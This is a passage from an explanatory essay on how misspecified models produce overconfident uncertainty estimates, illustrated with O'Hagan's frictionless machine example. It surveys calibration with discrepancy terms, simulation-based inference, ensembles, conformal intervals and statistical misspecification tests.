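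The statistician Tony O'Hagan makes a similar distinction for models based on equations. In *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (2016), he explains that a prediction can be wrong because the model's inputs or its structure are wrong, and that the standard tools of applied mathematics only trace the effect of the inputs. Deep learning has a comparable problem. In *Uncertainty quantification for deep learning*, Van Leeuwen, Chiu and Yang report that existing methods cover only some sources of uncertainty, and propose a framework that also counts imperfections in the network itself.

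### A machine without friction

The standard example is the "simple machine" of Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*. The machine turns effort $x$ into work. Without losses it would produce $\theta x$, where $\theta$ is its efficiency. Friction and other losses take a growing share as the effort increases, so the true output is

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + x/20}.$$

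The true efficiency is 0.65, the slope of this curve at $x = 0$, where the losses vanish. A modeller who leaves out friction fits the straight line $\theta x$ to noisy measurements. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives these results for measurements spread evenly between $x = 0.1$ and $x = 4$:

| Measurements | Estimated efficiency | Standard error | Distance from the true 0.65 |
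|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 standard errors |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 standard errors |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 standard errors |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | – |

The estimate barely moves as the data increase, but the standard error shrinks, so the modeller becomes more certain of a wrong value.

The limit is the slope that minimises the average squared error over the range of the data. For $x$ from 0 to 4 it is

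$$\theta^* = \frac{\int_0^4 x\,\zeta(x)\,dx}{\int_0^4 x^2\,dx} = \frac{\int_0^4 x^2\left[\frac{0.65}{1+x/20}\right]dx}{\int_0^4 x^2\,dx} \approx 0.566.$$

The term in square brackets is the work the machine produces per unit of effort, which falls from 0.65 at $x = 0$ to 0.54 at $x = 4$. The fit averages these values and gives the most weight to large $x$, where friction matters most.

The width of the interval follows from Bayes' rule, which combines a prior (what the modeller believed about $\theta$ beforehand) with the data to give a posterior (what to believe afterwards). If the prior is flat and the noise has a known standard deviation $\sigma$, the posterior for measurements $z_1, \dots, z_n$ is

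$$p(\theta \mid z) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n (z_i - \theta x_i)^2\right).$$

This is a bell curve centred on the least-squares slope, with standard deviation

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,\overline{x^2}}},$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the average of $x_i^2$. The measured outputs $z_i$ do not appear in this formula. Measurements that lie on a perfect line and measurements that bend sharply away from one give an interval of the same width.

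If the modeller estimates $\sigma$ from the scatter around the line, the bend widens the interval, but only because it is counted as extra noise. Casfor, Trunschke and colleagues (2025) warn in *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* that this can greatly overestimate the measurement noise. The interval still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as if the error from the bend would average out.

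The same happens in more complicated models. With $n$ independent measurements, the log posterior is $n$ times the average log-likelihood (a measure of fit) plus a prior term that doesn't grow with $n$. As $n$ grows, the peak therefore moves toward the best-fitting value, even if that value is wrong. The curvature at the peak grows in proportion to $n$, so the width shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

More data can even make an interval that contained the true value exclude it. With 31 measurements between $x = 0.1$ and $x = 2$, O'Hagan's estimate was 0.656 with a standard error of 0.038. This interval contained the true value by luck, because with unlimited data from the same range the estimate settles at 0.605. With unlimited data between $x = 2$ and $x = 6$, it settles at 0.529.

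Judging by its standard errors, the noise in O'Hagan's table is between 0.2 and 0.3. The best line stays within 0.1 of the true curve throughout the range, so a plot would show the bend only with many measurements. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) uses much quieter data, with noise of 0.01 and measurements from $x = 0.2$ to 4. The best-fitting slope is again 0.566. By the formula above, 31 measurements would give a standard error below 0.001, so the true value would be over 100 standard errors from the estimate. The bend would then be easy to see, but the interval formula would not account for it.

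The error carries over to the predictions. At $x = 6$, the machine produces 3.0 units of work, but the line fitted to 91 measurements predicts 3.43, with a standard error of 0.07.

O'Hagan's second example is a two-parameter model of an object that warms up in a hot medium, then cools as the medium cools. The model is $\theta_1 t\,e^{-\theta_2 t}$, where $t$ is time, but the true cooling is not exponential. O'Hagan fitted the model to 91 measurements from each of three time ranges and calculated the initial heating rate, the cooling rate, the peak temperature and the time of the peak. Eleven of the 12 estimates were about four or more standard errors from the true value. No range gave the best estimates of all four quantities. The earliest measurements gave the most accurate heating rate (10.57, against a true value of 10) but put the peak at $t = 5.0$ instead of 2.2. The latest measurements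 put the peak at 2.5 but gave a heating rate of 12.77.

### Adding a term for whatever is missing

An obvious response is to admit that the model is wrong and estimate the error too. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) introduced the most influential way to do this. For the simple machine, it replaces the fitted equation with

$$z_i = \theta x_i + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

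where $\varepsilon_i$ is noise and $\delta$, the discrepancy, is an unknown function. The prior for $\delta$ is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. In its plain form it favours smooth curves that stay near zero.

Adding a discrepancy term fixes predictions inside the range of the data. O'Hagan reports that the prediction at $x = 1.5$ becomes correct and improves with more measurements. The posterior for $\theta$ also becomes much wider and no longer narrows around a wrong value, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. In the results that Li and Xiong quote for 31 measurements, the average estimate is 0.535, further from the true value than the estimate without a discrepancy term.

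The difficulty is that the data determine only the sum $\theta x + \delta(x)$. For any efficiency at all, the discrepancy

$$\delta(x) = \zeta(x) - \theta x$$

makes the fit perfect. With the correct $\theta = 0.65$, the discrepancy is $-0.65x^2/(20+x)$, which is always negative and reaches $-0.43$ at $x = 4$. With $\theta = 0.57$, it stays between about $-0.11$ and $0.06$. A prior that favours small discrepancies around zero therefore favours the wrong efficiency. The flexible term has turned a misspecified model into an underspecified one, and the prior chooses among the solutions. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) describes the same problem for other flexible corrections, including neural networks.

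What helps is knowledge about friction. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan required the discrepancy to satisfy

$$\delta(0) = 0, \quad \delta'(0) = 0, \quad \delta'(0.5) < 0, \quad \delta'(1.5) < 0.$$

The conditions are that there is no loss at zero effort, that the loss starts gradually, and that it then grows. The second condition does most to separate the two terms. The slope of $\theta x + \delta(x)$ at the origin is $\theta + \delta'(0)$, so if $\delta'(0) = 0$, then $\theta$ must equal the real machine's slope there, which is 0.65. With these conditions, the average estimate rose to 0.641 for 31 measurements and was 0.638 for 61, so the extra data did not bring it closer to 0.65.

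Li and Xiong's method replaces the Gaussian process prior with an assumption about the average discrepancy, so its estimates depend directly on what the modeller supplies. Assuming that the discrepancy averages zero over the whole range gives an efficiency of 0.574. Assuming this only for efforts between 0.2 and 1, where friction is weak, gives 0.629. Supplying the exact total loss to friction gives 0.650, but a modeller who knew that loss would have little need for the method. In another example, a model of a falling ball omits air resistance, and its best-fitting gravitational acceleration is 7.4 instead of the true 10. The same kind of assumption gives estimates between 7.8 and 10.

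If the discrepancy comes from using a fast approximation to a trusted but slow model, the modeller can measure it by running both. Casfor and colleagues do this repeatedly for the parameter values that currently look likely. On the simple machine, their method corrected the bias in the estimate, but the width was still wrong. The method could help with an emulator's errors, but not with a mechanism the slow model also lacks.

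Even a good discrepancy term helps little far beyond the data. With the plain version, O'Hagan found that the prediction at $x = 6$ was acceptable but did not improve with more measurements between 0 and 4, and that predictions were worse at larger $x$.

### Neural networks trained on simulations

Many scientific models can simulate data but have no formula for the likelihood, the probability of the data given the parameters. Simulation-based inference handles these cases by training a neural network. The researcher draws parameters $\theta$ from the prior, simulates a data set $z$ for each, and trains the network to output a distribution $q_\phi(\theta \mid z)$ that gives high probability to the parameters that produced $z$. The loss is

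$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta),\; z \sim p(z \mid \theta)}\left[-\log q_\phi(\theta \mid z)\right],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. As Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, point out, only simulated data enter this loss. The real measurements appear once, after training, when the researcher feeds them to the finished network.

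This works well if the simulator can produce data like the real measurements. Otherwise, the network has to extrapolate. Suppose we measure the simple machine at $x = 2$ and $x = 4$ with noise of 0.01, and train a network on simulations without friction. In every simulation, $z_2$ is twice $z_1$, apart from noise. So the formulas $z_1/2$, $z_2/4$ and $(z_2 - z_1)/2$ all recover $\theta$ on simulated data, though they respond differently to noise. The real machine gives about $z_1 = 1.18$ and $z_2 = 2.17$, for which the three formulas give 0.59, 0.54 and 0.49.

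Training favours the formula that is least sensitive to noise, $(2z_1 + 4z_2)/20$, so an ideal network would give 0.552 with a standard deviation of 0.002. This is the exact Bayesian answer for a frictionless machine, but it is wrong for the real one despite its small standard deviation. An actual network may give a different answer, because the real pair falls short of $z_2 = 2z_1$ by almost nine standard deviations of the noise. No feasible training set would contain a pair like it, so the loss does not constrain the network's output there. The correct standard deviation is also 0.002 for every simulated data set, so no training example would teach the network to report a larger one.

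Approximate Bayesian computation, an older method, would make the problem easier to notice than a trained network, which always returns an answer. The older method simulates many data sets and keeps the parameters whose simulations fall within some tolerance of the real data. With a tolerance of 0.05 in this example, it would reject nearly every simulation, and a researcher would probably wonder why.

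Patrick Cannon, Daniel Ward and Sebastian Schmon published an early systematic study of such failures in 2022 and found that a mismatch between simulator and reality could badly damage the results. Deistler and colleagues' practical guide also warns that misspecification can have a "severe impact". *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (Rosso and Mayo, 2025) links misspecification to overconfident posteriors, particularly in amortised methods, which train one network and reuse it for every new observation. The diffusion models it covers can represent more complicated posteriors than earlier networks, but this does not add missing physics, such as friction, to the simulator.

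Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, discusses a filter that discards outputs to which a generative model assigns low probability density. On artificial data with known rules, it removed 95% of the spurious outputs. In science, however, an unusual output may be an error or a discovery, and researchers can't tell which from its density. The filter would also pass any error to which the model assigns high density. Rathkopf is still fairly optimistic about scientific uses, because researchers can combine confidence scores with theoretical constraints and outside checks.

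### When an ensemble reveals a gap

Another common approach is to train several networks from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions differ. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that one can treat this variation as uncertainty about the weights, and therefore about the predictions.

Whether this reveals a specification gap depends on the kind of gap. Write the prediction of the $m$-th network for a query $q$ as

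$$f_m(q) = w(q) + b(q) + e_m(q),$$

where $w$ is the truth, $b$ is the error that all the networks share and $e_m$ is the deviation of one network, which averages zero. The spread of the ensemble measures only $e_m$. Averaging $M$ independently trained networks leaves an expected squared error of $b^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e_m)/M$, so a larger ensemble removes the part that the spread can detect and leaves the part that it can't.

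The spread works for Rowan's ten networks, whose predictions diverged outside the training region, but it fails completely for the simple machine because every straight line fitted to the same data has the same slope. Fitting each line to a different random resample of the data would produce some spread, but only about as much as the standard error, which was already too small.

Weight decay, a small penalty on large weights that many builders add, can easily hide a gap that would otherwise be visible. In the example of two causes that always move together, $y = as + bc$ and the data fix only $a + b = 1$. Without weight decay, each network keeps its random initial value of $a - b$, so the networks disagree about what happens if $s$ rises by 4 alone, and their disagreement reveals the gap. With weight decay, every network ends up close to $a = b = 0.5$, because that pair has the smallest sum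 of squares among all pairs that sum to 1. The networks then all predict a rise of about 2, when the correct answer is 4.

Even without weight decay, the size of the disagreement between models is a poor guide to the size of their error. If the initial values of $a - b$ have a standard deviation of 0.1, the predicted rises average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the true value is ten standard deviations away. Starting from larger random weights would widen the spread without adding any information about the world. So although disagreement within an ensemble is good evidence of a gap, a lack of disagreement is only weak evidence against one. The spread between D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers likewise revealed little about the much larger loss of accuracy they all shared.

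### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction seems to avoid these problems because it doesn't assume the model is right. The simplest version sets aside $n$ calibration examples that the model did not train on and records the model's absolute error on each. For a 90% interval, it sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. If this error is $Q$, the interval for a new input $x$ is $f(x) \pm Q$, where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction.

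The guarantee follows from ranking the new example's error among the calibration errors. If the new example and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. It therefore falls at or below $Q$ at least 90% of the time, however inaccurate the model is.

We can apply it to the frictionless line, with the quieter noise of 0.01 and plenty of calibration data from $x = 0$ to 4. $Q$ is about 0.07, and the intervals contain 90% of new measurements from that range. At $x = 6$, however, the interval runs from about 3.33 to 3.46, while the true output is 3.0. The prediction's error is nearly six times $Q$, so the nominal 90% interval would almost never contain the measurement. The ranking argument fails because an example at $x = 6$ is not exchangeable with examples below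 4.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the range. At $x = 4$ the line is too high by 0.097, so the interval misses almost every time, and higher coverage at lower efforts offsets those misses in the average. A user who mostly runs the machine near full effort would get far less than 90% coverage, even within the range of the data.

Exchangeability is hard to verify when the model's error is unknown. *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration* (2026) tests its method on synthetic observations whose discrepancies come from the same random process as those in its calibration data. Even with this match, the paper says exchangeability "remains a working assumption". With real observations, a modeller would not know whether the discrepancies came from the same process.

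### Uncertainty in a network's weights

A recent preprint makes it cheaper to estimate the uncertainty of a large network. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, start from one trained network and ask how far its weights could move without fitting the data much worse. A network may have millions of weights, so they look for the few directions in which the loss curves most steeply. If $\lambda_j$ is the curvature in direction $j$, the variance of the weights in that direction is

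$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_j + 1/\sigma_0^2},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance and $\beta$ sets how much the data count. They draw random weights from this distribution, run the network with each set, and use the spread of its outputs as the uncertainty.

The standard Bayesian choice for predicting a number is $\beta = N/\sigma^2$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\sigma$ is the noise. The variance then shrinks roughly as $1/N$ in the steep directions, as it does for the simple machine. Edeling and Coveney instead use $\beta = 1/\sigma^2$, so the interval doesn't narrow just because there are more data. They find that this works better with only a few directions, though they do not call the standard choice defective, since a Bayesian posterior should contract as data accumulate.

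They then add directions until the 90% intervals cover at least 90% of a held-out calibration set. For a sum of two sine waves, their scaling needed two directions. The standard scaling needed 31 with 50 training examples and 43 with 1,000, and its predictions also got worse in the larger case. On concrete strength measurements, a network with about a million weights reached the target with three directions using their scaling. With the standard scaling, the intervals from 50 directions covered only about 60% of the calibration data.

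A third test used a network that generates molecules as strings of characters. Varying its weights in three directions reduced the number of valid molecules from 8,692 to 4,435 out of 10,000. Edeling and Coveney describe this as a sensitivity study. They did not expect it to improve the predictions, because the original network was already reasonably well calibrated.

The method covers uncertainty about the weights near a single trained solution. It omits distant solutions that fit equally well, which an ensemble might find, and functions that the architecture cannot represent. The calibration data for concrete were the remaining tenth of the same data set, so good coverage there does not show that the intervals would hold for a new kind of concrete.

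If we apply their scaling to the simple machine with a weak prior, the standard deviation of $\theta$ becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{\overline{x^2}}$, which no longer depends on the number of measurements. If the noise is 0.2, the 95% interval is about 0.57 ± 0.17 and includes the true value of 0.65. If the noise is 0.01 and we estimate $\sigma$ from the residuals, as Edeling and Coveney do for concrete, the interval is about 0.57 ± 0.04 and excludes the true value. The missing friction is the same in both cases, so whether the interval contains the true value depends on how noisy the instrument is.

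Highfield, a science writer who has co-written work with Coveney, writes in *How Science Works* (2026) that the method does not make AI generally trustworthy and that nobody has yet shown it can detect a chatbot's hallucinations. He also distinguishes uncertainty quantification from validation, which means checking whether a model represents the real system well enough for its purpose.

An earlier project by Coveney, Edeling and colleagues shows that parameter uncertainty is still worth measuring. They studied 60 of the 940 parameters in CovidSim, the epidemic model that helped persuade the British government to impose a lockdown in 2020, and found that 19 of them dominated the predictions. In one scenario, the average death toll over all the runs was almost double that of the single run in the published report. This difference came only from varying parameters already in CovidSim, and no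 setting of them could show the effect of a mechanism that its equations left out.

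## Can statistical tests reveal that something has been left out?

A model's error bars are only as good as its specification, but researchers can also test the specification itself by checking whether real data look like data the model would produce. *Unknown Unknowns*, the review of misspecification in physics, explains that such tests examine less than scientists want to know. It calls a family of models $P_\theta$ misspecified if

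$$P^\star \notin \{P_\theta : \theta \in \Theta\},$$

where $P^\star$ is the process that produced the data and $\Theta$ is the set of allowed parameter values. This is a strict definition, because $P^\star$ includes hidden variables and causes as well as the distribution of the measurements. An epidemic model without transmission from the dead is misspecified for Ebola even if it reproduces every case count. A test on case counts can only check the weaker condition that the model reproduces their distribution.

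The review groups the available tests into goodness-of-fit, data-splitting and closure tests. It recommends using them together, because each can miss errors that the others catch.

### Goodness of fit

In a classifier two-sample test, researchers mix real measurements with simulated ones, train a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and score it on the rest. If both follow the same distribution and appear in equal numbers, the classifier will be right about half the time. On 1,000 held-out examples, chance gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% would be strong evidence of a difference. On 20 examples, the standard deviation is 11 points, so 55% would be well within chance variation.

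A classifier's accuracy at telling simulated data from real data doesn't show how large or important the difference between them is. Suppose a simulator rounds its output to three decimal places while the instrument records four. A classifier based on the fourth decimal place would be right about 95% of the time, though few scientists would care about the rounding. A classifier can also miss a real difference if it was poorly trained.

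Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures a distance between the two distributions. It starts from a kernel, a score for how similar two data points are. A common choice is

$$k(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\epsilon^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $\epsilon$. If $X$ and $X'$ are simulated points and $Y$ and $Y'$ are real ones, then

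$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y).$$

This is the average similarity within each group minus the similarity between the groups. With this kernel it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. *Two-Phase Rapid Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) estimates it by averaging over all pairs in the samples, including each point paired with itself.

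For example, suppose a simulator produces the values 0 and 1 and an experiment gives −1 and 2. Both pairs average 0.5, so comparing averages would reveal nothing. With $\epsilon = 1$, the kernel is 0.607 at a distance of 1, 0.135 at 2 and 0.011 at 3. The average similarity is $(1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.607)/4 = 0.803$ within the simulated pair, 0.506 within the real pair, and 0.371 between them. So

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.803 + 0.506 - 2 \times 0.371 = 0.567.$$

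Samples this small often differ by chance. To set a threshold, researchers repeatedly draw two samples from the simulator, calculate the MMD between them, and find the value that only 5% of these comparisons exceed.

The result also depends on the kernel width $\epsilon$. At 0.01, each point in the example resembles only itself, so any two pairs of clearly different values score 1. At 100, all the points look alike and the score is almost zero. *Unknown Unknowns* therefore lists the choice of kernel as a source of bias.

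### Splitting data by regime

A random split puts the same conditions in the training and test data, so a model that works only under those conditions passes. Researchers can instead divide the data along a physical boundary, such as the one between low and high energies, and check whether a model fitted on one side works on the other.

The frictionless model of the simple machine shows the difference. With plenty of data for efforts from 0 to 4, fitting the model to two random halves gives an efficiency of about 0.566 in each, so nothing looks wrong. But fitting it to efforts below 2 gives 0.605, and fitting it to efforts from 2 to 6 gives 0.529. The model allows only one efficiency, so the disagreement shows that something is missing. Detecting it still takes enough data relative to the noise. With 31 measurements in each range and noise of 0.01, the difference of 0.076 would be more than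 40 standard errors. With noise of 0.25, roughly the level in O'Hagan's data, it would be only about two.

A cosmological model fitted to the cosmic microwave background, light from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, predicts how fast the Universe should be expanding now. That prediction disagrees with direct measurements from supernovae and other distance indicators. Physicists still debate whether this "Hubble tension" comes from new physics or from an error in the measurements.

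Splitting the data by regime cannot reveal an error that is the same in every regime. If the machine lost 13% of its work at every effort, its output would be $0.87 \times 0.65\,x \approx 0.566\,x$, and every subset of the data would give an efficiency of 0.566.

### Closure tests

In a closure test, researchers generate artificial data from a known law, run the full analysis on them, and check whether it recovers that law. This can expose programming errors, failed training and badly calculated uncertainties. But if they generate data from a frictionless machine with an efficiency of 0.65, the straight-line fit will correctly recover 0.65. The test cannot reveal that the model omits friction, because the artificial data don't contain any.

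Coverage checks for neural inference have the same limit. Researchers draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from them, and count how often the network's 90% interval contains the parameter that produced the data. Deistler and colleagues point out that a network can pass by returning the prior whatever the data. Errors can also cancel when the check averages over many simulated data sets.

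A closure test is more informative when the artificial data come from a different law than the one the analysis assumes. Adding friction to the artificial machine but not to the analysis would lower the estimated efficiency to 0.566, showing the modeller how much error the omission could cause.

*Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind on a galaxy survey. An earlier analysis had trained networks on 20,000 simulated galaxy catalogues, each reduced to 3,677 summary numbers. Its test set contained 500 new catalogues from the same simulator and 1,500 from two alternative simulators, which used different methods to identify clumps of dark matter. Estimates of $\sigma_8$, a measure of how unevenly matter is spread, were biased on the catalogues from the alternative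 simulators.

Leaving out the smallest scales largely fixed that problem. Yet some networks that had done equally well on simulated data gave substantially different answers on the real survey. This suggested that the real galaxies differed from those in the training simulations in some way that the alternative simulators had not covered.

### Comparing summaries of real and simulated data

Neural networks trained on simulations can give overconfident posteriors when real data differ from the simulations. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) presents a test to warn users when this may be happening.

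Their method trains two networks together. A summary network $h_\psi$ compresses each data set, such as a series of daily case counts, into a fixed number of summaries. An inference network then turns those summaries into a posterior $q_\phi$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\phi(\theta \mid h_\psi(x))\right] + \gamma\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\left[h_\psi(x),\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\right].$$

The first term is the usual loss for neural inference. The second, with weight $\gamma$, pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard bell curve, so that unusual summaries stand out. After training, researchers pass the real data through the summary network and calculate the MMD between its summaries and those of new simulations. They raise an alarm if the MMD exceeds a threshold that only 5% of equally large collections of simulated data would exceed. They need no real data for training and don't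 have to guess what is missing.

However, the test can detect a mismatch only if the summaries preserve it. In the earlier example of the simple machine, with measurements $z_1$ at $x = 2$ and $z_2$ at $x = 4$, the best single summary for estimating the efficiency was $(2z_1 + 4z_2)/20$. Its value for the real machine, 0.552, is typical of the simulated values if the simulator covers efficiencies from 0 to 1. The friction is visible in $z_2 - 2z_1$, which is about −0.2 for the real machine but within a few hundredths of zero in the simulations. A network limited to the first summary would discard this evidence.

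In Schmitt and colleagues' first experiment, each data set contained 100 points on a plane, and the network had to estimate the two coordinates of their centre. With two summaries, the test detected errors in the prior but missed changes in the points' scatter and contamination with other data. With four summaries, it detected all three.

The four-summary network's estimates got worse when the scatter was wrong or the data were contaminated, while the two-summary network's estimates barely changed. But a good estimate of the centre can still come with an interval of the wrong width. If the real scatter has twice the assumed standard deviation, a network that keeps only the averages cannot detect the difference, and its interval will be about half as wide as it should be.

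In a model of human reaction times, Schmitt and colleagues replaced 10% of the responses with fast guesses, very slow responses or a mixture. The summary distance rose from 0.45 for clean data to 2.68 for fast guesses and 1.18 for slow responses. The error in the network's posterior also rose more for fast guesses, from 0.25 to 2.66, than for slow responses, where it reached 0.55. They measured this error against a slower, more exact calculation with the same model, so it doesn't include any error in the model itself.

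Their most realistic experiment used a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany. They simulated epidemics without one of its components and calculated how often the test would notice:

| Component absent from the simulated epidemics | Detection rate with one time series | With five |
|---|---|---|
| Public-health interventions | 99.8% | about 100% |
| The process that turns infections into reported cases | 78.9% | about 100% |
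| A "carrier" stage of the disease | 63.1% | about 100% |

In each case the trained model contained a component that the data lacked. A specification gap caused by a missing mechanism is the reverse, so the detection rates for omissions could differ.

The test did not flag the real German data from 1 March to 21 April 2020, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because the German data are a single time series, and with one series the test misses 37% of epidemics without the carrier stage.

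### When there is only one data set

Many sciences have just one outbreak, one climate record or one Universe to compare with a model. Pierre and colleagues explain that researchers can be confident a single observation reveals a mismatch only if it falls outside the range of data the simulator produces. A wrong simulator's range may still include the one observation they have.

Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, argue that MMD is too noisy when data sets are few. Their test trains a network to estimate a model's evidence,

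$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

which is how probable the simulator makes a data set $x$, averaged over the prior. They then calculate the share of simulated data sets with lower evidence than the real one. If that share is below 5%, they reject the model. Deistler and colleagues recommend a similar check before any inference network is trained, and warn that simply plotting each summary may miss unusual combinations. In the machine example, both outputs are within their simulated ranges, and only their relationship is wrong.

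Chatha and colleagues simulated 1,000 outbreaks with an SIR model in a population of 100, and asked whether the test would reject four other models. With a 5% threshold and a correction for running several tests, these were the results:

| Model tested | How often the test rejected it |
|---|---|
| SIR (correct) | 3.6% |
| Risk of infection does not depend on the number infected | 42% |
| Nobody recovers | 42% |
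| Infected people are not infectious at first | 35% |
| Immunity can wear off | 3.7% |

The last model behaves almost like SIR when immunity wears off very slowly, so the test was unlikely to detect the difference. But the test also missed the other three models more than half the time. Chatha and colleagues suspect that many of the simulated data sets contained too little information, for example because no outbreak took off.

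Comparing the fitted models' predictions with the data gave worse guidance. Choosing the model with the smallest average error would have selected a wrong model in every trial, the constant-risk model in 90% of them and the no-recovery model in the rest.

They then analysed a real influenza outbreak from 1971 on Tristan da Cunha, a remote island in the South Atlantic. Of 284 islanders, 273 fell ill, 92 of them twice. The team tested six possible explanations for the reinfections and a baseline model in which everyone who recovers is immune. Seven tests at the 5% level could have up to a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, so they corrected for this. After the correction, they could not reject any of the seven models.

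The test failed to reject the baseline model, which makes a second infection impossible, although a third of the islanders had one. The network's only input was the number of new cases, averaged over three-day periods, and those averages don't show who fell ill twice. The medical records are enough to refute the model, but the test didn't use them.

Comparing the models' evidence was more informative. It counted strongly against the baseline and favoured two explanations: a delay before recovered people become immune, and a mutation of the virus. An earlier analysis had favoured the delay but not the mutation. Such a comparison only ranks the candidates, all of which may be wrong. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, also caution that relying on evidence is problematic when the summaries leave out relevant information.

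Another approach works with one data set and needs no separate test network. Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025), in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, train several inference networks and treat disagreement about the real data as a possible sign of misspecification. The galaxy networks disagreed in this way. Networks can also disagree because they had too few simulations to learn from, so disagreement alone does not identify the cause.

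Such checks are now easier to run. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a software package for neural inference, includes tools that compare summaries of real data with summaries of the training data. But *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) still lists misspecified simulators as a major challenge.

### Why passing every test does not confirm a model

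Better tests cannot remove one limit. Suppose that mechanisms A and B give exactly the same distribution of observations. Any test is a rule for turning observations into a decision, so

$$\Pr(\text{reject} \mid A) = \Pr(\text{reject} \mid B).$$

If the scientist's model is A and the test rejects A 5% of the time when A is true, it will also reject A only 5% of the time when B is true. More observations of the same kind do not help.

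For example, the machine with a constant 13% loss has the same output as a lossless machine with an efficiency of 0.566. Someone who wants to predict the output can use either description, but an engineer deciding whether better bearings would help needs to know which is correct. Measuring the waste heat could settle the question, because it is a different kind of observation.

Akhmetzhanova, Cuesta-Lazaro and Mishra-Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows*, describe the same difficulty in cosmology. Exploding stars and black holes push gas around, and some of the effects may look like a change in $\sigma_8$. If a simulator gets those effects wrong, the real data can look normal while the estimate of $\sigma_8$ is biased. Akhmetzhanova and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of observation that respond differently to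 each effect.

Passing a test can still be useful evidence. If a test detects a particular omission with probability $\pi$ and gives false alarms with probability $\alpha$, passing it multiplies the odds of that omission by

$$\frac{1 - \pi}{1 - \alpha}.$$

With a detection rate of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, this factor is about 0.39. Passing the test would then lower the probability of the omission from 50% to 28%. With a detection rate of 99.8%, the probability would fall to about 0.2%. If the two mechanisms give identical observations, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate ($\pi = \alpha$) and the factor is 1, so passing the test provides no evidence. The calculation also needs a detection rate, which nobody can estimate for an omission nobody has thought of.

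### Alarms that do not matter, and alarms without a cause

A test can also detect a real mismatch that makes no practical difference. Suppose a machine has no friction, but its sensor reads 0.001 too high. If the noise is 0.01, 3,600 measurements between $x = 0$ and $x = 4$ are enough to detect the offset at three standard errors. Ignoring the offset changes the estimated efficiency by less than 0.0004. With enough data, a sensitive test will reject almost any model, including many that are good enough for their purpose.

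Both *Unknown Unknowns* and Akhmetzhanova and colleagues therefore treat detection and harm as separate questions. Versions of the simple machine show all four combinations:

| | Efficiency estimate barely affected | Efficiency estimate badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Test raises an alarm** | Small sensor offset, thousands of measurements | Growing friction, precise measurements |
| **Test finds nothing** | Small sensor offset, few measurements | The same 13% loss at every effort |

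Akhmetzhanova and colleagues test summaries that a network has learned for estimating the parameters of interest, so that mismatches in the raw data that are irrelevant to those parameters are less likely to trigger an alarm. As the machine example showed, though, such summaries can also discard the evidence of a harmful mismatch.

Even when a statistical test detects an important discrepancy, it rarely identifies the cause, because it usually checks the physical theory, the description of the instrument, the numerical approximations and the neural network together. The fault may be in any of them. In 2011, for example, the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The measurements conflicted with accepted physics, but physicists eventually traced the problem to faulty equipment that affected the timing.

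More specific tests can help identify what was left out. Akhmetzhanova and colleagues blur simulated maps of matter and gas by different amounts and repeat their test at each level of detail. A mismatch that appears only in fine detail would point to small-scale processes such as exploding stars, because cosmologists understand the large-scale effects of gravity better.

In *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024) add many distortions to simulated data and train networks to recognise each one. A strong response from one network suggests where the model fails. To account for the number of tests, they compare the smallest p-value from the real data with the smallest from each of many undistorted simulations. They demonstrated the method on GW150914, a gravitational-wave signal. The method can look for thousands of distortions at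 once, but only those that someone has thought to simulate.

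## Can targeted experiments and written rules expose what a model has not learned?

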